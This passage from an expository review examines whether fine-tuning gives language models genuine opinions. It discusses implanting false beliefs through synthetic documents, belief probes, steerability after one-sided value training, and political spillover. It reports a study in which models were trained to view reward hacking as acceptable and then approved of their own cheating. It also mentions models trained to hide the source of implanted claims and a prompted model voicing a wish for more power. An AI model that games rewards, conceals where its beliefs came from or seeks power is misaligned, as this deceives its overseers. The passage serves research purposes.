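This reply shows that an opinion doesn't require perfect consistency, but whether a particular model is consistent enough would have to be measured. The reply also treats two kinds of reversal alike. A model that gives a car dealer's view when a user asks for one is following an instruction, as a barrister does when she argues for whichever side has hired her, and people don't conclude from this that she has no views of her own. A reversal is much stronger evidence against the model having an opinion when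 the new wording means the same as the old and calls for no particular perspective.

People and models also differ in what happens after someone points out an inconsistency. If someone tells the shopkeeper that she has endorsed both the ban and its opposite, she'll probably give up one of them, and her friends can remind her next week. A model may also apologise and correct itself, but as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a standard model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of the last one. The same contradiction will be there for the next user unless someone retrains the model.

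The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest when training has changed little besides the model's answer to one wording of the question. It weakens if the model gives compatible answers across rewordings, negations and related tasks without being asked to play a role.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

The most thorough tests of this kind are for factual claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures the "belief depth" of claims that an experimenter has implanted in a language model, meaning the extent to which they behave like knowledge from ordinary training. The researchers tested whether models applied a claim to related problems, held on to it when challenged, and represented it internally as they represent true statements.

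Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others described earlier events that had not happened, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The claims they call egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

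They compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights so that the network links a subject to a different object, such as France's capital to Rome. AlphaEdit works on short factual statements, so they had to break each story into single sentences.

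The remaining method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The researchers first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true, with supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote many examples of each, and revised them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short tag before each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. When trained without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

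The tests of general application asked about the claim indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A separate model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompting and SDF did well on these tests, but less well on practical tasks involving the egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest.

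When challenged, models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) kept their claims more often than prompted models did. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models then gave up their claims only slightly more often than before, while the prompted models did so much more often. SDF models also held out better in a four-turn debate against another model, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent.

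Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position partway through in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe, so this result may not hold for future models.

The internal test used a linear probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. The probe classifies an internal state by a weighted sum of its numbers. After either prompting or SDF, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models passed this test even though they often abandoned the same claims under pressure.

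The researchers then tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and trained probes specifically to tell truth from falsehood, even among implanted claims. They trained each probe on all but one of the topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the SDF claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the probes might have responded to some quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

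SDF was least successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text stating the same law, it identified the law as false.

### Pretending to believe

The gravity model supports a common criticism of these tests. A critic can argue that language models have many tendencies resembling a believer's, which may conflict, rather than clear beliefs that an experimenter could look up. On this view, whether the gravity model "believes" the law depends on whether the examiner gives it a calculation or asks it to criticise a text.

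Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true and to answer every question accordingly. The model scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. A researcher who had used only the easier tests would have concluded that the model believed the claim when it was only pretending.

The result also depends on how replies are scored. In some of the tests, Slocum and colleagues discarded replies that favoured neither the claim nor the truth. Under this rule, a model that affirmed a claim in 40 replies out of 100 and hedged in the other 60 would score 100 per cent. An assistant may well hedge on a question like the car ban, so the rule could make a model that mostly avoids the subject look like a firm supporter.

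Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared inside a special tag in its instructions. They counted a reply as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the instructions as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the original model scored 0.09. It scored 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a claim but nearly always said where it had come from, so its score would have been higher under a more lenient rule.

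Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which raised its scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training directly targeted part of what the test measures. As a check, they translated the network's intermediate states into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "mistaken". Such terms were rare when the trained model used a false claim from the tag, but the model abandoned these claims more readily than SDF models did when challenged.

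The role-play objection still applies after these refinements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a claim implanted by SDF may still be part of a role, or hold only in some contexts, and that it is just as hard to tell what an untuned model believes. The car model's original No therefore needs testing too. If the untuned model gives up its No after one counterargument, it would be unfair to require the new Yes to last through four rounds of debate. Besides, people can hold an opinion and still change it when they hear a good argument.

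A defender of the dispositional account can accept most of the criticism. If a belief is a bundle of tendencies, different tests will measure different parts of the bundle. The gravity model is then an in-between case, like the person who professes equality and acts otherwise. The defender must also accept that, for some models, there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether they hold an opinion.

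Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and left beliefs about values for future work. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested something closer to an opinion. They used synthetic documents to present reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The trained models spoke favourably of it and approved of their own cheating. The researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. Learning to cheat made the models behave badly in other ways too, as though they still linked cheating with bad character. This should not have happened if they had really come to treat cheating as acceptable. Telling a model during this later training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider bad behaviour. A model can thus express a new attitude consistently in conversation but still respond to later training as if it held the old one.

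### What a bare Yes leaves out

The success of SDF is poor evidence that answer-only training gives a model an opinion, because the two methods supply very different data. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. They state the claim, give reasons for it and describe its consequences in many settings. An SDF model can draw on these details when it defends its claim. Answer-only training on the car question just repeats the word "Yes", so any reasons the model gives must come from what it learned elsewhere.

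Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents mattered even when their number stayed the same. In one experiment, they replaced the 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. The model answered direct questions about as well as before but was much worse at applying the claim to related problems. A correct answer to the training question is therefore weak evidence of anything broader. Answer-only training offers even less variety than the paraphrases did, but this comparison alone doesn't show that it has no broader effect.

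Training a model on choices can sometimes change more than which choices it makes. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. If the user picks a cheap flight with two stops, the model should favor cheaper flights in the next round.

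An ideal assistant would assign a probability to every possible set of user preferences, update those probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice the user made, and recommend the flight with the highest expected value for the user. The researchers compared two copies of Gemma-2 9B, a small language model. Both were trained to output a choice of flight, and only the source of the training answers differed. One copy was trained to match the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the mistakes that even an ideal assistant makes when it has seen little evidence. The other was trained to give the user's actual choice, so its training answers were always correct.

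| Measurement | Trained on the ideal assistant's choices | Trained on users' actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correct response when researchers alter the internal belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a formula turns the internal belief into a choice | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Random guessing would give about 0.33 in the first row and about 0.5 in the second.

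Both copies were coherent in one respect, in that changing the order of the evidence hardly affected their accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from both copies, with smaller errors in the one that had learned from the ideal assistant. To test whether the copies used these estimates, the researchers replaced part of the internal state with a pattern for a particular preference, such as a strong preference for low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have changed, and stayed the same otherwise. The copy that had learned from users' actual choices did little better than chance. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, it had a belief-like state that failed the requirement of use.

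The last row of the table shows how much each copy lost between its internal estimates and its recommendations. The researchers used the ideal assistant's formula to calculate the best flight from the estimates that the probes had read. This improved on the first copy's own recommendations by only 0.02 but on the second copy's by 0.09. The second copy contained information about the user that it didn't fully use in its answers. Transplanting internal states from the first copy into the second raised its score in the alteration test from 0.52 to 0.61, well below 0.77. The second copy therefore had worse estimates and made worse use of them.

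These beliefs concern a user's taste in flights and last for one conversation, so they differ from an opinion about cars. The comparison is still useful because the training targets, like the Yes answers, were choices without arguments. The better-trained copy saw choices that varied from case to case but followed a consistent rule, so a network that learned the rule could predict them all. Training on repeated Yes answers to the car question creates no comparable pressure to form a view about cars, since always saying Yes predicts the training answers just as well as a view about cars would.

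## What answer-only training does to explanations and free text

If the stricter form of the reweighting claim is right, a model trained to answer Yes will explain a Yes as it did before training. An experimenter can test this by prefilling, which means writing the opening of a model's reply and letting the model continue. In the car example, she starts the replies of both the untuned and the trained model with "Yes", collects several hundred continuations from each, and checks whether reasons such as exhaust fumes are equally common in both sets.

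### Running the test

Counting reasons misses any that the experimenter didn't think to look for. She can also take explanations the trained model wrote after "Yes" and compute each one's log-probability under both models. The average difference estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over explanations. She should then repeat the test with "No". Prefilling the answer matters more there, because the trained model now answers "No" in only about one reply in a hundred.

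Training targets often end with a marker that stops the reply, so a model trained on "Yes" plus this marker learns to stop after "Yes", which leaves no explanation to study. To avoid this, experimenters can leave the marker out of the loss or ask for reasons in the prompt. They also need a comparison model trained in the same format on unrelated questions, such as "Is Paris in France?", because any training on short answers might make explanations shorter or plainer.

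None of the closest studies ran exactly this test. Some gave two models the same preceding text, but they examined general assistant training. Another inserted answers into replies without training the models. The studies that trained on answers alone did not hold the answer fixed while comparing the reasons.

### Few tokens change, but a reason takes few tokens to choose

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied what turns a base model into an assistant. For each of 1,000 requests, they had an assistant, Llama-2-7b-chat, write a reply by always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position in the reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

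The assistant's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues count a position as "shifted" if the token ranks lower than third in the base model. Fewer than one position in ten was shifted in each of the three pairs of models they compared. The tokens at shifted positions were mostly matters of style, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In a reply about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length. Agreement also increased as the reply went on.

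These models are old, but newer work has found similar proportions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, repeated the method and found that, for one kind of training, 78.9 per cent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 per cent were shifted. It also reports that after reinforcement learning, the shifted words were closely tied to calculation and decision-making, not just to style.

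Answer-only training is much narrower than training an assistant, but it could still change a model's explanations substantially, because one or two tokens can determine which reason the model gives. Suppose the untuned model's most likely continuation of "Yes, because of the" is "noise", and the trained model's is "fumes". Once "fumes" is in place, both models may finish the sentence about lung disease in the same way. In a 40-token explanation, they would agree at 39 positions, or 97.5 per cent, even though they would always give different reasons when writing their own explanations.

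Ranks also hide changes in probability. If "fumes" was already the first choice and training raised its probability from 0.4 to 0.9, Lin and colleagues' method would record no shift.

Later studies suggest that base and trained models disagree mostly where a reply could continue in several ways. *Nudging* (2024) found more disagreement where the base model was less certain, and inserting the trained model's tokens at those points was enough to make the base model behave like the trained one. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tracked a language model for mathematics through reinforcement learning and found that its probabilities moved steadily further from their starting values, with the change increasingly concentrated in a small share of tokens. Finding that only a small share of tokens changed is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasons stayed the same.

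### When a model takes back the answer

A model may also abandon an answer that someone else typed for it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept for each model only those it answered the same way across seven rewordings. In one version, they started the model's reply with about 25 words in favour of the option it normally rejects, cut off mid-sentence. They recorded whether the model ended up choosing that option, then asked it whether anyone had inserted text into its replies.

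Claude Opus 4.5 normally prefers independent video games to blockbusters. When it was given an opening that praised blockbusters, it continued the praise for a few lines and then wrote that it preferred independent games.

With openings of this kind, Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign in 12 per cent of cases. In 28 per cent, it kept to the inserted side but correctly answered afterwards that the text was not its own. Reversals were more common when the researchers tampered with the model's reasoning before the answer, with Opus 4.5 abandoning the inserted position 48.6 per cent of the time.

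Whether a model changed sides and whether it detected the inserted text depended on different features of that text. In each of the eight models tested, the odds of changing sides were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. An unfamiliar writing style made Anthropic's models more likely to identify the text as foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they changed sides. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the models were reacting to tampering or just returning to their usual answer.

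These rates probably overstate the problem for the car question. A single "Yes" carries much less style than 25 words of argument, and the untuned model already gives that answer in one reply out of five. Instead of prefilling, the experimenter can generate a thousand replies and keep the roughly two hundred that begin with "Yes". This would be impractical with a model that says "Yes" once in ten thousand replies, and such a model may well be more likely to retract the answer.

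Suppose that after a typed "Yes", the untuned model reverses itself in 15 per cent of continuations and the trained model in 1 per cent. Strictly speaking, the explanations have changed, because a reversal is part of what follows the "Yes". But the reasons in the other continuations may be the same as before. Experimenters should report reversals and reasons separately so that they don't mistake a drop in reversals for new arguments.

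More fundamentally, prefilling is an imperfect substitute for training because a prefilled "Yes" affects one reply, while training can also affect essays and traffic plans that never include the word. Researchers have to train a model and read what it writes to learn about those effects.

### Worse explanations after training on answers

Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant, on four sets of multiple-choice questions in science, logic and mathematics. They trained it to give the text of the correct option without reasons. They then asked the original and trained models to explain their reasoning before answering. They collected 16 replies to each question, and a larger model graded the reasoning for coherence, clarity, relevance, depth and accuracy.

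| Question set | Trained model's explanation better | Trained model's explanation worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-Rat (algebra) | 11.3% | 26.9% | −15.6 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 11.3% | 34.6% | −23.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 9.6% | 36.0% | −26.4 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 14.7% | 45.6% | −30.9 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Accuracy, however, rose from 71.7 to 87.4 per cent on OpenbookQA, though it barely rose on AQuA-Rat. Villa-Arenas and colleagues suggest that choosing among ready-made answers does not encourage a model to spell out its reasoning. They then trained the model to prefer its better explanations, which reversed most of the loss.

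Training on answers can therefore change explanations even when the training data contains no explanations. The claim that a model explains a given verdict as it did before training could still be true, since it covers only replies that begin with the verdict. The grades also measure quality, so a model that gave the same reasons more clumsily would score lower. And the questions had correct answers, unlike the car question.

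### Training on one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues trained models on choices between values, so their experiment is closer to the car example. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question concerns one of six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. One dimension runs from questioning authority to deferring to it, and another from tolerating uncertainty to wanting things settled. A question about uncertainty might ask whether to plan a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open.

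Dierking and colleagues trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one for each end of each of the six dimensions. They used 1,417 questions for training and kept 1,536 for testing, including all the questions about work and family and a third of those on other subjects. Each training answer was a sentence that named the preferred action without giving reasons.

These targets varied from question to question but all expressed the same value, much as the flight recommendations in the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues varied but had something in common. Training on the single word "Yes" might well have narrower effects.

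When the prompt asked for no particular perspective, the trained copies of Llama chose the trained side on 100 per cent of new questions about familiar subjects. They did so on 99 per cent of questions about work and 99 per cent about family, the two subjects absent from training. For example, a copy trained to favour flexible holiday plans would also favour flexibility in the office. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

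The researchers then removed the two options and asked the copies of Llama, none of which had trained on free-text answers, to explain their view of each situation in a few sentences. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the position in each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 was the strongest support for the trained side and 4 was neutral. The average before training was exactly 4 because each value had one copy trained in each direction, so the model's original leanings cancelled out. The average rose to 5.54 after 48 single-question updates, 5.90 after 251 and 6.11 after 1,314, and ended at 6.09.

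If training had changed only how the model opens its replies to the trained questions, these scores would have stayed near 4. The results fit better with training having made the model more likely to answer as a speaker who holds the trained view, even when no one asks it to. Before training, Llama's free-text answers scored 6.28 on average when the researchers told it which side to take. After training, the copies supported the trained side nearly as strongly without any instruction.

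The scores don't measure whether the reasons changed, because the rating model was instructed to judge the position regardless of the answer's quality or length. A reply that recommends planning a trip because it saves money can get the same score as one that recommends it because surprises are stressful. Researchers could find out whether the reasons changed by sorting the untuned model's free-text answers by side and comparing the reasons for each side with those the trained copies give for the same side.

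### Asking for the opposite view

A model's default stance is the position it takes when the prompt specifies no perspective. A developer may want to change only this default. If the car model now answers Yes by default, it should still answer No when a user asks for the view of a motorists' association. Steerability is how reliably a model adopts a perspective when prompted to.

To measure steerability, Dierking and colleagues added a principle to the prompt, such as giving priority to personal choice, and emphatically told the model to follow it even against its own recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model picked the matching action under each of two opposing principles. For Llama, 88 per cent of the test questions were steerable before training, 27 per cent after 48 updates and 0.9 per cent at the end. When a question was not steerable, Llama chose the trained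 side under both principles.

A mixture of speakers predicts this failure once training has gone on long enough, but a pure change of default does not. The instruction specifies which view to take, so training that altered only the answers to neutral questions would not have changed the answers to these prompts.

Some training methods, however, come close to changing only the default. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting they tried, but its steerability depended on how strongly training penalised departures from the starting model. Steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a strong penalty (β = 0.5) and fell below 25 per cent with a weak one (β = 20).

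The supervised copies of Llama lost less of their steerability in free text than on multiple-choice questions. After 1,314 updates, they followed both principles on only 0.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers asked the same copies to write in favour of the opposing side, their answers averaged 4.89 on a scale where 7 meant full support for the requested side. This was a large drop from 6.28 but still on the requested side of neutral, and the final copies scored 5.12. So a copy that no longer picked the collectivist option could still write a mildly collectivist answer. GPT-4.1 mini's free-text answers also stayed highly steerable until the last two stages of training, in a sample of 75 answers per stage.

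The loss was therefore partly specific to multiple-choice questions, the format used in training. A researcher who tested only that format would conclude that the opposing view had vanished, but the model could still express it in free text, though less well than before.

The reinforcement learning results fit this account less neatly. With β = 10, the default of the trained copies of Llama stayed on the side the untuned model favoured, even when training pushed the other way. Yet their free-text steerability, averaged over both sides, fell to 4.31, lower than the 5.38 of copies trained with β = 1,000. A newly acquired opinion can't explain this loss, because the default hadn't followed the training. General damage may be part of the explanation, since these copies gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.13.

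The same kind of damage could distort the multiple-choice results for supervised training. The loss for Llama compared the two options only with each other, so both could become improbable relative to everything else the model might write. In three of the twelve copies, the probability of the answer letters fell close to zero, so the comparison was between two tiny probabilities. But six copies still gave the letters a probability of at least 0.8, and their steerability was no better, at 0.9 per cent or less. Dierking and colleagues trained each copy only once, so their results don't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

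### Recognising the opposing answer

A model that doesn't follow an instruction might fail to identify which answer the instruction calls for, or it might identify that answer and still give its usual one. To separate these failures, the researchers showed the model a principle and two actions, and asked which action matched the principle. They told it the question was not about its own preference. To pass, Llama again had to answer correctly for both principles.

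Its pass rate fell from 76 to 11 per cent, roughly in step with its steerability. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also could not identify the right answer. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to that inability and only a small share to refusal.

I think Llama's 11 per cent pass rate could also mean that the habit of choosing the trained side carried over to a new question in the same format. A model that guessed at random on each prompt would pass about a quarter of the questions, and one that always picked the trained side would pass none, so Llama did worse than random guessing. The copies may still have contained the information needed to answer the new question.

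A smaller experiment on political opinions also suggests a weaker link between recognition and steerability. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans in Pew Research Center surveys. Training towards one side lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 per cent. The low starting points make these results harder to interpret, though policy questions resemble the car ban more than questions about holiday plans do.

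The researchers next tried to restore recognition directly by training the final copies of Llama on recognition questions with the correct answers for both sides. This training included no instructions to adopt a view.

| Measurement on Llama-3.1 | Untuned | After training on one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
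| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free text by default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text when told a side (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The last row averages over instructions to take either side, so the fall after one-sided training looks small. Recognition and steerability both passed 90 per cent after a few updates, while most copies kept their new default. The recovery extended to work and family, where steerability reached 94 and 93 per cent, and to free text, although the recognition questions were all multiple-choice.

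After one-sided training, the copies probably kept the ability to represent the opposing view but stopped using it when a prompt called for it. If the training had erased that ability, the copies would have had to relearn what the view implies in situations the new training didn't cover. They recovered too quickly and too widely for that to be likely.

The recovery doesn't prove this, because recognition questions pair each principle with the right action and could have retaught some of the lost connections. They also resemble the steering prompts in wording, as Dierking and colleagues note, and may only have taught the copies to respond to the principle again. After recognition training, seven of the twelve copies gave the answer letters a probability below 0.2. In the other five, where that probability was at least half, steerability still averaged 95 per cent. The copy trained towards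 short-term thinking also lost its default, with the share of its answers on the trained side falling to 35 per cent.

The free-text answers show that, before any retraining on recognition questions, the fine-tuned copies could still argue for the opposing side when asked, though less strongly than the untuned model. So even if the car model chooses Yes under every instruction, someone would need to ask it for an essay against the ban before concluding that it can no longer argue that side.

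## Whether training on one topic shifts opinions on others

If a language model is a mixture of speakers and fine-tuning gives one of them more weight, a model trained to support car bans should also move towards that speaker's other opinions, such as support for congestion charges. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of Llama on a value, and the effect carried over to questions about work and family, but these questions tested the same value in a new setting. A harder test uses questions on subjects that are connected to the training data only because the same sort of person holds both opinions.

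Such a test also needs two copies of the model, trained to give opposite answers. Suppose the car model supports congestion charges in 26 per cent of its replies before fine-tuning, and a developer trains one copy to answer Yes to the car ban and another to answer No. If the Yes copy then supports the charges 50 per cent of the time and the No copy 15 per cent, the trained opinion probably caused the difference. If both copies support them 45 per cent of the time, the increase must come from something the two training runs share, such as the short answers.

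### From economics to crime and the environment

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They prepared 200 questions about economics, with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing all income, including capital gains, on the grounds that wealth is concentrated at the top. The answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers checked that none strayed from economics. They then trained three copies of the model, one on each set of answers.

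They then asked the copies about ten other subjects. GPT-4.1 itself rated the political lean of each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the change from the untuned model for four of the subjects.

| Subject | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
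| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Graham and colleagues use "breadth" for the range of subjects on which a model's lean changes significantly. Both politically trained copies moved in the expected direction on all ten subjects, and the effect extended to everyday matters such as holidays and food. Answers barely changed on the negative control, a set of 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

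Because a language model that judges political lean may itself lean left or right, the researchers turned 159 questions into choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, and counted the letters each copy picked. The right-trained copy chose the left-leaning option 23 per cent of the time, the balanced copy 60 per cent and the left-trained copy 84 per cent. The replies contained only a letter, so a change of tone couldn't have produced this result.

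The balanced copy also moved right on all ten subjects in the judged replies, though by much less than the right-trained copy. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1, which already leans left. A simpler explanation may be that the copy learned to be even-handed. A reply that gives both sides equal weight scores 0.5, so a left-leaning model that learns to reply this way moves right on the scale without adopting any right-wing view. On economics questions kept out of training, the balanced copy averaged 0.50 and the untuned model 0.54.

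Some of the right-trained copy's shift may likewise come from losing its original lean. Measured from the balanced copy instead of the untuned model, the shifts on criminal justice are −0.21 and +0.31. The two politically trained copies differ by 0.52 whichever starting point is used, so this gap is better evidence than the individual shifts that the content of the answers mattered.

The researchers also used 1,506 questions from Pew surveys to score how closely each model's answer probabilities matched the answers of Democrats and Republicans. The right-trained copy matched Republicans more closely than the balanced copy did (0.703 against 0.690) and Democrats less closely (0.71 against 0.724), as a mixture would predict, although the differences are small. The balanced copy is a useful comparison because balanced training itself raised both scores, from 0.662 for Republicans and 0.71 for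 Democrats. Right-leaning training left the match with Democrats at 0.71, so comparing the right-trained copy only with the original model would not show a move away from Democrats.

In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model, the judged replies moved right by 0.04 after right-leaning training and by 0.06 after balanced training, which served as the control, so they provide no evidence that the right-leaning content had an effect. In the forced choices, however, the right-trained copy picked the left-leaning option 21 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the balanced copy and 39 per cent for the model before training.

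### What sort of speaker

Training on material that a company might use had similar effects. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 62 slanted answers about practical finance, such as pricing and portfolios, and its opinions shifted about three quarters as far as they had with the academic answers. Training on fifty answers that traced individual workplace complaints to systemic causes moved the model nearly as far left as the left-leaning economics answers had.

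Some results don't fit on a single left-right scale. One copy, trained to discuss music as a snobbish admirer of the classical repertoire, moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). In a conference poster about the work, Graham and colleagues suggest that their models adopt specific personas based on details of the data, though they don't yet know the mechanism. An old-fashioned professor with environmentalist views is a plausible speaker, so the result is compatible with a mixture of speakers. However, a fair test would require describing that speaker before seeing the results, which nobody did.

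The researchers also asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road and whether to stir clockwise. The untuned model chose the option associated with "right" 47 per cent of the time, the right-trained copy 54 per cent and the left-trained copy 42 per cent. These shifts are harder to explain as imitation of a particular kind of speaker, because conservatives have no political reason to stir clockwise. The effect of training seems to have spread through the double meaning of "left" and "right", and similar associations between words could account for some of the shift on political questions.

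### Five examples or two hundred

A model can also pick up an opinion from few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few example questions and answers into the prompt without changing the model's weights. If fine-tuning only makes the model favour speakers it could already produce, putting the same examples in a prompt should make it favour the same speakers.

Graham and colleagues gave the untuned GPT-4.1 five examples drawn at random from the training data and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws. They define "amplification" as how much further fine-tuning moves a model than prompting does.

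On new economics questions, the prompted model came close to the fine-tuned ones. Right-leaning examples moved it by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24.

The two sides differed much more on the ten other subjects. Fine-tuning moved the model by an average of about 0.2 in either direction. Five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by 0.15, with a shift to the left on every subject, but five right-leaning examples moved it by only 0.01. The right-leaning examples moved it somewhat to the right on the environment (−0.08) but slightly to the left on criminal justice (+0.07), where fine-tuning produced one of its largest shifts to the right. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a cheap way to preview the direction of fine-tuning's effect. It worked well for the left-leaning data but would have misled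 a developer planning to train on the right-leaning data.

Amplification alone does not show that training created something new. The fine-tuned copy saw 200 answers, four times each, while the prompted model saw five. In a hypothetical mixture of two speakers, both give right-leaning answers on economics, but one is a free-market economist with liberal views on crime and the other is a conservative with severe ones. The economist is initially 100 times as likely as the conservative, but the conservative is 5 per cent more likely than the economist to give each training answer.

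After five answers, the economist still outweighs the conservative by 78 to 1, so the model sounds right-wing on economics and liberal on crime, much like the prompted GPT-4.1. After 200 answers, the conservative outweighs the economist by about 170 to 1, and the model takes on the conservative's views on crime. In this mixture, reweighting alone produces a large shift that would not be visible after five examples.

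To test whether this explains the real results, researchers could put 5, 20, 80 and 200 examples in the prompt and fine-tune separate copies of the model on the same sets. Each answer is about 150 words long, so all 200 come to about 30,000 words, which fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. The researchers could then pair prompted and fine-tuned models whose economics answers have shifted equally, and compare their answers on each of the other subjects. If the prompted models match the fine-tuned ones as the number of examples grows, the extra examples explain the amplification. If they level off far short of the fine-tuned ones, or settle into a different pattern, the explanation must involve more than the number of examples.

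This comparison has to be made subject by subject, because an average can hide large differences. Graham and colleagues prompted a model with ten examples to imitate one that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim consciousness. The two models expressed twenty attitudes at similar average rates, 27.4 per cent for the prompted model and 31.5 per cent for the fine-tuned one. But the prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for the fine-tuned one.

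A gap that persisted at 200 examples would still be ambiguous, because developers train assistants not to make extreme statements, and a prompt may be unable to overcome this. Graham and colleagues asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?" A judge classed 28 per cent of the right-trained copy's replies as extreme, and none from the untuned model or the balanced copy.

But on prompts that pushed harder for extreme content, the right-trained copy became more extreme in both directions. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on right-wing themes and from 0.11 to 0.31 on left-wing themes, which included excusing communist atrocities. Balanced training also raised both scores. Selecting a right-wing speaker can't explain the rise on left-wing themes, so the copy had probably also lost some of its general restraint.

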